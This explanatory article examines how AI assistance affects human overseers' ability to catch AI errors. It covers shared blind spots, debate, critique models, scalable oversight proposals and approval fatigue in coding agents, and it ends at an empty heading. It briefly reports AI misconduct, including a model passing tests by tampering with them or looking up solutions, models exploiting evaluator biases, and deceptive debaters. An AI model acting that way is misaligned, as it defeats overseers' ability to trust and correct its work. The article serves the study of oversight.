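# When AI systems train and coach their human overseers

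## What it means for an AI system to coach its own overseer

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI system produces or does, with the power to correct, reject or stop it. Developers rely on it when they train language models on human ratings, as do hospitals when radiologists review scans that software has already marked up. European Union law requires it for high-risk systems. Increasingly, the people doing the checking get help from the system itself, such as explanations of its answers, sources, critiques and confidence scores. The question is whether people who work this way every day can still notice when the system is wrong.

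*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this arrangement. Each of 106 freelance raters answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The rater first recorded a guess, then saw the answer and reasoning of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 argued that option B meant "can only scream", so option A had to be right. About half the raters also saw a list of six things to look up, written by GPT-4. It gave the meanings of the two verbs high priority and the nuances of Lojban idiom low priority. After about twenty minutes of online research, without other AI tools, the rater gave a final probability.

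The raters knew that the model was usually but not always right. A quarter of its answers were wrong, and each of these came with an argument in its favour. Experts who reviewed the wrong answers thought that at least one of the six pieces of advice given with each would probably steer a non-expert towards the truth, though often fewer than half would. If GPT-4 had misunderstood Lojban grammar, the same misunderstanding would shape its answer, its argument and its advice on where to look for mistakes, and a conscientious rater could spend twenty minutes confirming dictionary entries that nobody doubted. Recchia and colleagues call the wider problem a dependency trap, in which people want AI help where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need human judgement to establish that the help remains sound.

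### Overseers, assistance, coaching and independence

An overseer is a person who checks an AI system's output or actions and can correct, reject or stop them. This includes freelancers paid per question as well as university tutors. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight such tutors for three months while they reviewed a learning assistant's chats with 159 statistics students.

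Some papers define oversight more narrowly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reserves "human oversight" for deliberate activity that includes monitoring and intervention, and judges its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person who acts as a gate from one who acts as a switch. A clerk who must click "approve" before anything can happen is a gate, and is part of the process. An overseer is a switch, because the process runs without her but she is prepared and able to step in. One person can hold both roles, though Baum and Laux warn that running a process makes it harder to keep a critical distance from it.

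*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Coaching mostly affects epistemic access. An overseer who has a stop button, plenty of time and the intention to use both may still fail to notice a problem, because what she knows about the case came from the system.

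The EU's AI Act addresses many of the same points. Its rule on human oversight, as currently published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act take effect on 2 December 2027.

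Assistance is anything an AI system shows an overseer during a task, and it varies widely in how much judging it leaves to the overseer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated the output of one fact-checking assistant into search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score, and showed different raters different combinations. A page of search results leaves nearly all the judging to the rater, while a verdict with a confidence score leaves very little.

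Coaching is repeated assistance that changes how a person does the task later, whether or not anyone intended to teach. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. The system raises alerts by itself, and the clinician can override its priorities or act when it has raised no alert. Over a long period, its predictions reshape the clinician's sense of what a patient in danger looks like. The clinician still relies on that altered sense when overruling the system, so frequent overrides would not prove that the clinician's judgement was independent of the system.

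Independence is the degree to which an overseer's chance of missing an error is unaffected by the AI having made it. Baum and Laux suggest a test in principle, asking whether the person could have formed the same judgement by other means. They treat the answer as a matter of degree and leave measuring it to empirical work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a ratio to measure independence. The paper is about software that AI models write, defend and test, but the measure fits a human checker just as well. An experimenter plants errors that did not come from the AI, then divides the checker's miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on the planted ones. A ratio of 1 means independence. Someone who missed 20% of planted errors and 40% of the AI's would score 2. If the planted errors were easier to spot than the AI's, even an independent checker would score above 1.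 Ghanem is right that independence is a property of a reviewer and a model together. The same reviewer may be independent of one model and not of another, and may lose independence from either by reading its verdict before forming a view.

### How the system reaches the overseer's judgement

There are three routes, and a study designed to measure one of them can easily miss the others.

Advice on the case at hand is the most direct form of coaching. The rater sees the AI's verdict, "accurate", and moves towards it, when she would have judged differently without seeing it. To detect this, an experimenter gives comparable people the same cases with and without the assistance, then splits the results by whether the AI was right. The split matters because a pull towards the AI's answer helps when the answer is correct and does harm when it is wrong. The unassisted group matters because, as Strigini,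 Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) point out in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, a person who has received wrong advice does not necessarily perform like a person who has received none. She may do worse because the advice misled her, or she may have learned to ignore the tool and merely find it distracting.

An overseer can also carry what she learns into later cases, for better or worse. Strigini and colleagues expected readers of mammograms (breast X-rays) either to grow complacent about a detection tool's prompts or to get better at spotting its failures. A rater who has read a thousand good critiques may learn to check dates, but she may also learn to skip whatever the system tends to leave unchecked. To find out, researchers can switch off the assistance, give her fresh cases, and compare her with people who did the same amount of work unaided. The fresh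 cases must include errors typical of the AI. If coached people have improved on errors in general but got worse on those, they have also learned the AI's blind spots.

An overseer can lose skills she stops practicing. If the system always finds the sources, she stops looking for them, and her ability to find them fades. The system's help hides this loss, and her results may look better than ever. The loss shows up when she is tested without help before and after the assisted period, and her performance drops more than that of colleagues who kept working unaided. A decline in catching errors of every kind suggests lost practice, while a decline only in catching the kind the AI itself makes suggests learned blind spots. Real data will seldom separate the two this clearly, since both can happen to the same person in the same few months.

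### Why a second check helps only where its errors differ

Strigini and colleagues studied breast-cancer screening, in which software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. They argued that a second look helps because lapses of attention are partly random, so two looks are less likely to miss a feature than one. But errors are also partly systematic, because every reader and every algorithm finds some cases harder than others. A second checker that struggles with exactly the same cases adds little where help is most needed.

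Ghanem sets out the mathematics, which goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee on software reliability. For each case x, let b(x) be the chance that the AI makes an error, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses the error if it is there. If nothing but the case itself links the two failures, the chance that an error gets through, averaged over all cases, is

P(error passes) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

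where E stands for the average and Cov for the covariance. Multiplying the two average failure rates gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero. It is positive when the cases that trip the AI also trip the checker, and negative when the checker happens to be strongest where the AI is weakest. Shared difficulty pushes it up even between checkers who have never been in contact, because some cases are hard for everyone. Assistance can add to the link by handing the checker the very considerations that led the AI astray.

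For an overseer and an AI system there is a simpler way to write the same probability, which holds however the two influence each other:

P(error passes) = P(AI wrong) × P(overseer misses it | AI wrong)

The vertical bar means "given that". Developers reduce the first factor by building a better system. Coaching can raise or lower the second.

How much an aid helps therefore depends on which cases it is good at. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with figures they chose to be realistic in size. In their example, the reader and the tool together miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the tool's miss rate tenfold on the easy cases, which make up nine-tenths of the total, lowers the combined miss rate only to 18.7%, because a missing prompt barely affects the reader on those cases. The same cut on the rare difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%.

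### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer with no AI help misses 30% of the errors, so 30 pass. A second reviewer uses the system's on-screen assistance and has long experience working with it. She misses only 5% of the errors that the assistance reveals, for instance by showing a source that contradicts the answer. The assistance does not reveal the other errors, so she misses 80% of them. These are shared errors, which the AI makes and the assisted overseer tends to miss.

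If 20 of the 100 errors are shared, 16 of them pass, along with 4 of the other 80, for a total of 20. That is a third fewer than the 30 that pass with no help. If 40 are shared, 32 of them pass, along with 3 of the other 60, and the total of 35 is worse than with no help. If s is the shared proportion, help makes no difference to the total when 0.80s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.30, which gives s = 1/3.

Most evaluations would report overall accuracy, which also falls when the reviewer rejects correct answers. Suppose the unassisted reviewer rejects 90 of the 900 correct answers and the coached reviewer rejects only 18.

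| Reviewer (invented figures) | Errors passed | Correct answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 30 | 90 | 88.0% |
| Coached, 20 shared errors | 20 | 18 | 96.2% |
| Coached, 40 shared errors | 35 | 18 | 94.7% |

Coaching raises accuracy by more than six points in both cases, but it strengthens the protection against the AI's errors in one and weakens it in the other. A manager who saw only the last column could not tell which had happened. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) likewise warned that medical software can make decisions worse in ways that common assessment methods miss.

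The break-even point depends on how skilled the reviewer is without assistance. If she missed only 15% of errors, coaching would start to do harm once shared errors passed about 13% of the total, so coaching is more likely to make a good reviewer worse. A better AI system may not solve the problem. Suppose developers halve its errors from 100 to 50, but the ones they remove are all errors the assistance would have revealed. Of the 40 shared errors and 10 others that remain, 32 or 33 would get past the reviewer, only slightly fewer than the 35 before.

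The example may overstate how much coaching is to blame. It assumes that the unassisted reviewer is equally likely to miss any error, but the errors an AI system fails to reveal may simply be hard to find. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers and software can fail on the same cases without either influencing the other. Measuring how much of the 80% the assistance causes requires comparing reviews of the same errors with and without help.

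### Terms for what can go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and neglect evidence against it. Over-reliance is the outcome of doing worse with assistance than without it on cases where the AI is wrong. The AI Act treats the two as the same, but a person can have the tendency without being harmed by it if the evidence on screen happens to be good. Jain and colleagues measure over-reliance this way, sorting cases by whether the assistant's final verdict was wrong. They note a weakness in this method, which is that a wrong verdict can come with sound search results.

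Deskilling is the loss of ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with a machine's help.

Homogenization is growing similarity in what different people write, notice or conclude after using the same system. It matters wherever an organisation relies on several overseers to catch one another's mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors will both miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but the full 30% if they always miss the same ones. For most uses of remote biometric identification, the AI Act requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the value of that rule depends on how often the two would make the same mistakes.

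### The positions in dispute

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind are hopeful. They argue that people and AI systems have different strengths, so AI help can make people better supervisors, even of systems that outperform experts. Such proposals are called scalable oversight or amplified oversight. In terms of the worked example, their proponents are betting that good design can keep the shared proportion low.

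Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction, and extend Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation erodes the skills its operators will need when it fails. On this view, the figure to monitor is the 30% miss rate without assistance, which rises each year while the assistance hides it.

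Ghanem takes a third position, arguing that human independence erodes with exposure but can be preserved if organisations protect it. For example, they can have people commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's, and have them keep practising unaided. Ghanem also doubts that every independent check needs a person. A conventional program-analysis tool can provide one because it doesn't share a language model's tendencies, though it can only test for certain kinds of fault.

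The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Mitchell and colleagues criticize current designs and propose better ones, and Jain and colleagues treat over-reliance as a main obstacle. They differ on what happens by default and on how much work it takes to maintain an overseer's judgement. The hopeful view would be better supported if assisted people caught more of the AI's errors than unassisted people did, even after months of use. An advantage that shrank over time, or disappeared when the assistance was switched off, would be evidence against it.

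## The case that AI help makes better overseers

One reason to expect AI help to make better overseers is that people often do badly without it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review short pieces of code that contained deliberately inserted bugs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each piece. They still caught far fewer of the bugs than language models did, partly because they did not always know the software libraries involved. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on questions ranging from general knowledge to spotting deception. The majority vote of unaided people was right 49.9% of the time, while the small model GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time. Those people were online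 recruits, and specialists would do better in their own fields, but AI systems produce work in every field and there are not enough specialists to check it all.

Refusing AI help therefore has risks too. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds they rate highly. If the raters keep overlooking some flaw, training will not remove it and may even make it worse. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues warned in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that a model can learn to give answers that look good but exploit the evaluator's biases.

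Help can also remain worthwhile at a higher proportion of shared errors when tasks are harder. The invented reviewer missed 30% of errors on her own, and help did harm once shared errors exceeded a third of the total. If the task were so hard that she missed 60% on her own, and the other figures stayed the same, help would do harm only once the shared proportion passed 73%.

Proponents add that checking is usually easier than doing. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from computer science. A computer can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, but anyone can quickly confirm that a proposed trip does so. The main proposals for AI-assisted oversight all try to turn judgements people cannot make into checks they can carry out.

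### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed that a person should get help from copies of the AI system she is training. Suppose she has to choose the better of two public transit designs for a city. She splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost, whom it would serve and what could go wrong. Copies of the system answer these, and she combines their answers into a verdict. The developer then trains the system to give that verdict directly. The improved system can answer harder subquestions, so she can use it to take on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. In the paper's notation, a system X learns to imitate Amplify^H(X), which stands for the human H working with several copies of X.

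At first the AI, X, answers at random and the person does everything. Later she mostly coordinates, and eventually X might even choose the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues keep a person in the process because no outside measure defines a good answer. Weighing cost against convenience is a value judgement, and they want X to learn it from how she combines the answers to the subquestions.

Here, X is both the helper and the system being judged. As a safeguard, the method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. The advantage doesn't need to be large, because X can learn from even a slightly better answer. But coordination does little to correct a mistake that every copy makes. If X underestimates construction costs, for example, all the copies will give low estimates.

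Errors can also build up between levels. A person who needs three correct sub-answers, each with a 95% chance of being right, will get all three only about 86% of the time if the errors are independent. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their experiments, where the combined system was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below.

Those experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program took the place of the person. X learned almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. The program needed to show between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per problem, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. However, the program could look up basic facts, such as whether two points in the network were directly connected, without asking X. It used these facts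 to test X's suggestions, and it returned a question mark when the sub-answers conflicted. Someone comparing transit systems has few such facts to check suggestions against. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments don't show whether people can break up real problems.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person also inspects the system each time training changes it, still with the system's own help.

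### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues propose that a user judge each AI agent with help from one trained earlier. They start from reward modelling, in which a user rates an agent's behaviour, a second model learns to predict her ratings, and the agent trains to get high predicted ratings. This works only if she can judge the behaviour. For harder tasks, she first trains an agent on something simpler, then uses that agent to help her judge the next one, and repeats the process as the tasks get harder.

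One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and assessing a whole novel for every round of training would take too long. AI assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and comment on the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so the user can train and judge the assistants herself.

The argument that the assistants' errors won't become hers depends on two assumptions. The first is that judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer can be as hard as finding it. They suggest solving this by asking for an explanation, because explanations are easier to evaluate than to produce. But an explanation may not be enough. The raters who read GPT-4's mistaken argument about Lojban had an explanation, and it was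 part of what could mislead them.

The second assumption is that the assistants' jobs cover everything that matters. If nobody checks some aspect of the novel, nothing constrains how the writing agent handles it. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list things to check and another look for omissions, which helps if the second agent notices what the first has missed.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes in one generation become bigger ones in the next. If training could keep mistakes from growing, for instance by using several assistants or training some to look for errors, researchers could argue that each generation is safe because the one before it was, as in a proof by induction. But the overseer's share of the work shrinks at each step, so she has fewer chances to notice that the argument has failed. The generations may also not be separate in practice. Leike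 and colleagues think it might make more sense to train all the agents together, and say that the agents might share parameters or even be copies of one agent. The overseer would then once again be getting help from the system she is judging.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed making the helpers compete. Two AI agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person doesn't need to know about passports in advance, because each agent has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other's case.

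Irving and colleagues see an advantage in having the same model play both sides of a debate, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. They also consider letting each side see the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily to refute. The protection depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this claim as something to test, and it may hold for some questions and not others.

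There is a mathematical reason to hope that a limited judge could supervise a far more capable system this way. Let H be a judge that can only make quick checks, meaning checks whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question q. If one agent supplies evidence x, H can settle questions of the form

∃x H(q, x)

which is to say, "is there some x that passes the check?" Adding an opponent who replies with y gives

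∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

so that Alice now needs a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

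For example, Alice might state how many primes there are below a billion. If Bob disagrees, she gives separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he says is wrong. They keep halving the range, and after about thirty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test without having to count the primes.

The result depends on perfect play, which in the original design might take the honest side an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. The method also works for AI systems that behave partly at random.

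In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues had a program act as judge and identify handwritten digits from six visible pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, and one of them always argued for the truth. The experiment therefore showed that competition can bring out the truth when one side knows it, but did not test what happens when neither does.

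A later study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), used human judges for debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, in a design meant to rule out judges who already knew the answers. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, so the judges were still wrong more than four times in ten. On related subtopics, the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant.

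### Critiques and CriticGPT

A simpler idea is to show the overseer a list of possible faults. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to summarise passages of text and to criticise the summaries. They used a single model because any information the summariser has about a mistake should also be available to the critic, while an outside critic might lack it. But the critic is also likely to miss any mistake the summariser has no information about.

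People who saw up to eight of the model's critiques found something to criticise in 78% of its summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone. The additional criticisms were not necessarily good ones, so Saunders and colleagues also had people write summaries and hide a flaw in each. Reviewers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. This is good evidence that critiques help, but people wrote these flaws. Nobody had a list of the true errors in the model's own summaries to compare with the reviewers' criticisms.

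The team also tested whether the model's critiques mentioned every problem it could detect. They picked the better of two summaries in two ways, by the model's own score for whether each summary was flawed and by how serious its critiques were. Using the score led to better choices, which suggests that the model could detect problems it did not put into words. This gap did not shrink in larger models, although their critiques were more helpful. Saunders and colleagues accept that an overseer who depends on critiques will miss problems the model cannot describe.

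CriticGPT was OpenAI's attempt to make this work on real training data. McAleese and colleagues started both CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT in their study from the same checkpoint, a saved stage of a model's training, so the critic was a close relative of the system whose work it reviewed. They then trained it as follows:

1. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They were asked to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
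2. The contractors compared several AI critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug was.
3. A reward model learned to predict their preferences, and CriticGPT trained to score well on it.

The contractors had to find bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed, so the training directly targeted the critic's blind spots. It could address only the blind spots exposed by bugs that a person could think of and insert.

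On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They did report fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself. Contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they were better at removing its false alarms than at finding bugs it had missed.

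McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. This comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because it had already selected suspicious answers and the reviewers could see its arguments. Still, the critic found hundreds of errors in data that was about to be accepted as good examples.

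None of this shows how CriticGPT affects errors that ChatGPT and CriticGPT share. People wrote the inserted bugs, and the "natural" ones came from answers in which a human rater had spotted the problem, so neither set could include ChatGPT errors that raters had overlooked. The flawless-answer test did include such errors, but it counted only those that the critic pointed out. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and that consistent biases in ratings could make the trained model worse.

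### AI systems that teach people about themselves

Critiques help with one answer at a time. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want a model to deliberately coach people on how it works, so that they understand it better the next time. Most interpretability research examines a model's internals, but Kim and colleagues propose a long conversation in which the model tracks what the person understands, offers explanations without being asked, and adjusts them as the person learns.

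Kim and colleagues point to work by Schut and colleagues, who taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from the superhuman program AlphaZero. An AI that taught these concepts through conversation could find out which kinds of position a player already understands, set puzzles just beyond that level and answer questions. Kim and colleagues fear that without this kind of teaching, people will fall further behind the systems they use.

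In this proposal, the model being judged is also the teacher, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they assume it cooperates. In mid-2025, they thought that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted to use that period to catch up. They write that agentic interpretability may not be the right tool for a model that successfully deceives people, and that directly inspecting a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better.

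They do suggest one way to question a model that might mislead. In what they call "open-model surgery", researchers disable or amplify parts of the model while it explains the effects, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence the researchers can see for themselves. They also think a long conversation alone could expose contradictions. The paper leaves testing these ideas to future work.

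An honest model can also mislead the overseer it teaches. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models often lack insight into why they behave as they do. A model that handles long documents badly may not detect this weakness, and would then leave it out of its teaching. An overseer who learned about the model mainly from the model itself would have no reason to be careful with long documents.

The way Kim and colleagues propose to measure success is part of the remedy. After the lessons, the person predicts what the model will do with new inputs, and the researchers compare her predictions with what it does to see whether she has learned the truth about it. But the test will only cover long documents if someone includes them among the inputs, and that person should not have learned what to test from the model.

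### When the helper has the same blind spots

The main objection to all these proposals is that a helper related to the judged system may fail where that system fails. The evidence suggests that using a helper from another developer only partly protects against this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are especially similar when the models share a developer or a base architecture, and also when they are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of this trend.

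*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation is expected because an unlikely event that happens makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human figures come from different questions. Even so, a second opinion from another company's model is less useful than it appears.

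*Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) describes critic models that sometimes kept to their own mistaken understanding even after seeing the correct answer. The researchers got better critiques by making the critic restate the correct answer first, but this is possible only when someone already knows the answer.

Defenders can argue that a helper's blind spot need not harm the overseer, provided she looks just as hard as she would without help. If a critic overlooks a bug, such a reviewer is no worse off than she would have been without the critic. But if the critic's silence reassures her, she will miss bugs that she would have caught alone. The CriticGPT contractors deleted comments more often than they added them, which is compatible with this effect.

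Competition between models answers part of the objection, because it gives one copy a reason to expose what another would hide. But it cannot reveal a fact that neither copy has, and it depends heavily on the judge. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they already wanted to believe, and suggested using several judges, selecting the better ones and teaching people to judge well.

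The judge's task also gets harder as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses debate to produce ratings for training, summarises a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate gave the overseer the best chance of success for a given gap in skill, but the overseer's chances fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

Breaking work into checkable parts makes each step easier for the person overseeing it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies this idea to debate by having AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simple points that a weaker judge can verify. A judge who cannot follow an argument about a long calculation may still be able to check the one line in dispute.

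Some problems are hard to divide into separate parts. Saunders and colleagues give the example of climate policy, which raises economic questions that may themselves depend on climate predictions. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide tasks into parts, people did better on some kinds of question but no better at detecting deception, perhaps because the parts concerned what a conversation was about and not whether the AI was deceiving anyone. People may judge every part correctly and still miss a problem that falls outside all of them. This approach therefore depends on people choosing well what to check. If the AI makes that choice, it can leave out problems it doesn't recognise.

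The remaining reply is to use a helper from an earlier generation that people have already checked. People have had time to see how reliable it is, and if its developer kept it out of the new system's training, the two are less likely to have developed the same faults. But it probably learned from much of the same data, and it may be too weak to recognise new kinds of mistake. This approach needs good human judgement most at the beginning, when people check the first generation with little or no AI help. If they miss a fault then, it can carry over into the help that later overseers receive, and those overseers will have less experience of working without AI.

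## The case that AI help wears overseers down

Factory overseers got too little unaided practice long before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where computers controlled the process while human operators watched, ready to take over. Designers often automated a plant because they thought people were unreliable, yet they left operators the tasks they did not know how to automate, including handling breakdowns.

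### Bainbridge's argument

The core of the argument fits into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Automation takes over routine control and leaves the operator to monitor it and step in when it fails.
2. People build and keep the skill of diagnosing and correcting faults by using it and seeing the results.
3. Monitoring a system that works well gives them little chance to use it.
4. When the automation fails, something unusual has probably happened, so stepping in takes more skill than routine control.
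5. Therefore automation leaves operators least prepared for the cases where they are most needed, and the more reliable it is, the less prepared they will be.

Bainbridge supported the claim about skill with studies of plant operators. Experienced operators move the output smoothly to a new level with few actions, while beginners overshoot and the output swings around the target. Operators who have only watched the plant for years may control it like beginners again. They then have trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also find it harder to recall knowledge of the process that they haven't been using, and they lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

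Vigilance experiments have shown that even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The first people to oversee automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

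Bainbridge also made an argument that applies from an operator's first day, before any skills fade. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Debate, critiques and breaking tasks into parts are meant to solve this problem by giving overseers checks they can carry out. These methods maintain overseers' skills only if the checks happen to exercise them.

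The argument about fading skills is in some ways weaker for AI than for chemical plants. A lawyer who reviews contracts drafted by an AI system still reads contracts all day, which exercises more of her expertise than watching dials would. Current systems also make enough mistakes to give her practice at catching them. Bainbridge accepted that operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of experience, and concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

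The argument is stronger in other ways. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a language model's wrong answers often read as smoothly as its right ones. She also warned that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets no practice in thinking independently, and wondered whether people would learn less from a display so clear that it required no thought. Both worries apply directly to an overseer whose AI system finds and explains the evidence.

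### Tired overseers and unpractised ones

Someone overseeing a coding agent may have to approve its plan, authorise individual commands and review the finished work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents make this work harder than necessary, and that extended use wears down the abilities oversight requires. Their slogan, "Oversight degrades the overseer", refers to two processes. Within a working session, dense output and repeated requests for approval tire people, who start to skim and accept. Over months, people who no longer do the work themselves lose expertise.

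Rest can cure tiredness but not lost expertise, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Mitchell and colleagues can point to an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies as evidence of lasting loss of expertise, but much of their case is about attention and judgement in the moment.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem, which it calls "oversight saturation". Agents produce more than people can review, and the volume grows with the number of agents. Reviewers come to trust the output, approve requests by reflex and disengage, and may eventually lose the knowledge needed to judge the output. This can happen well before any failure gets past them, so the absence of missed failures is poor evidence that the reviewing works.

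The best evidence of declining attention comes from Claude Code, a coding agent that used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. Its developer, Anthropic, described the resulting "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, and the company arranged an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the displayed text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

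Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most human approvals with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The decline could partly reflect differences between the testers who saw the dangerous command early and those who saw it late. But five in six missed it even early on, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. People seem to have treated the requests as a formality from the start.

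Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because a plan is often more open to revision than a single command. But the contrast suggests that the form and frequency of a request affect how closely people look at it.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found a similar mixture of care and shortcuts in interviews with 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. The developers set limits before starting, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. But they found the agents' code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers, so their habits may not be typical.

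Relying on tests is efficient if the tests are sound and the agent isn't exploiting them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, reports that a model in training passed the tests on 28.57% of tasks by illegitimate means, such as looking up the solution or tampering with the tests. After the developers added extra checks and monitoring, the figure was 0.56%. A developer who saw only the test results could not have told these passes from legitimate ones.

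### The paradox of supervision

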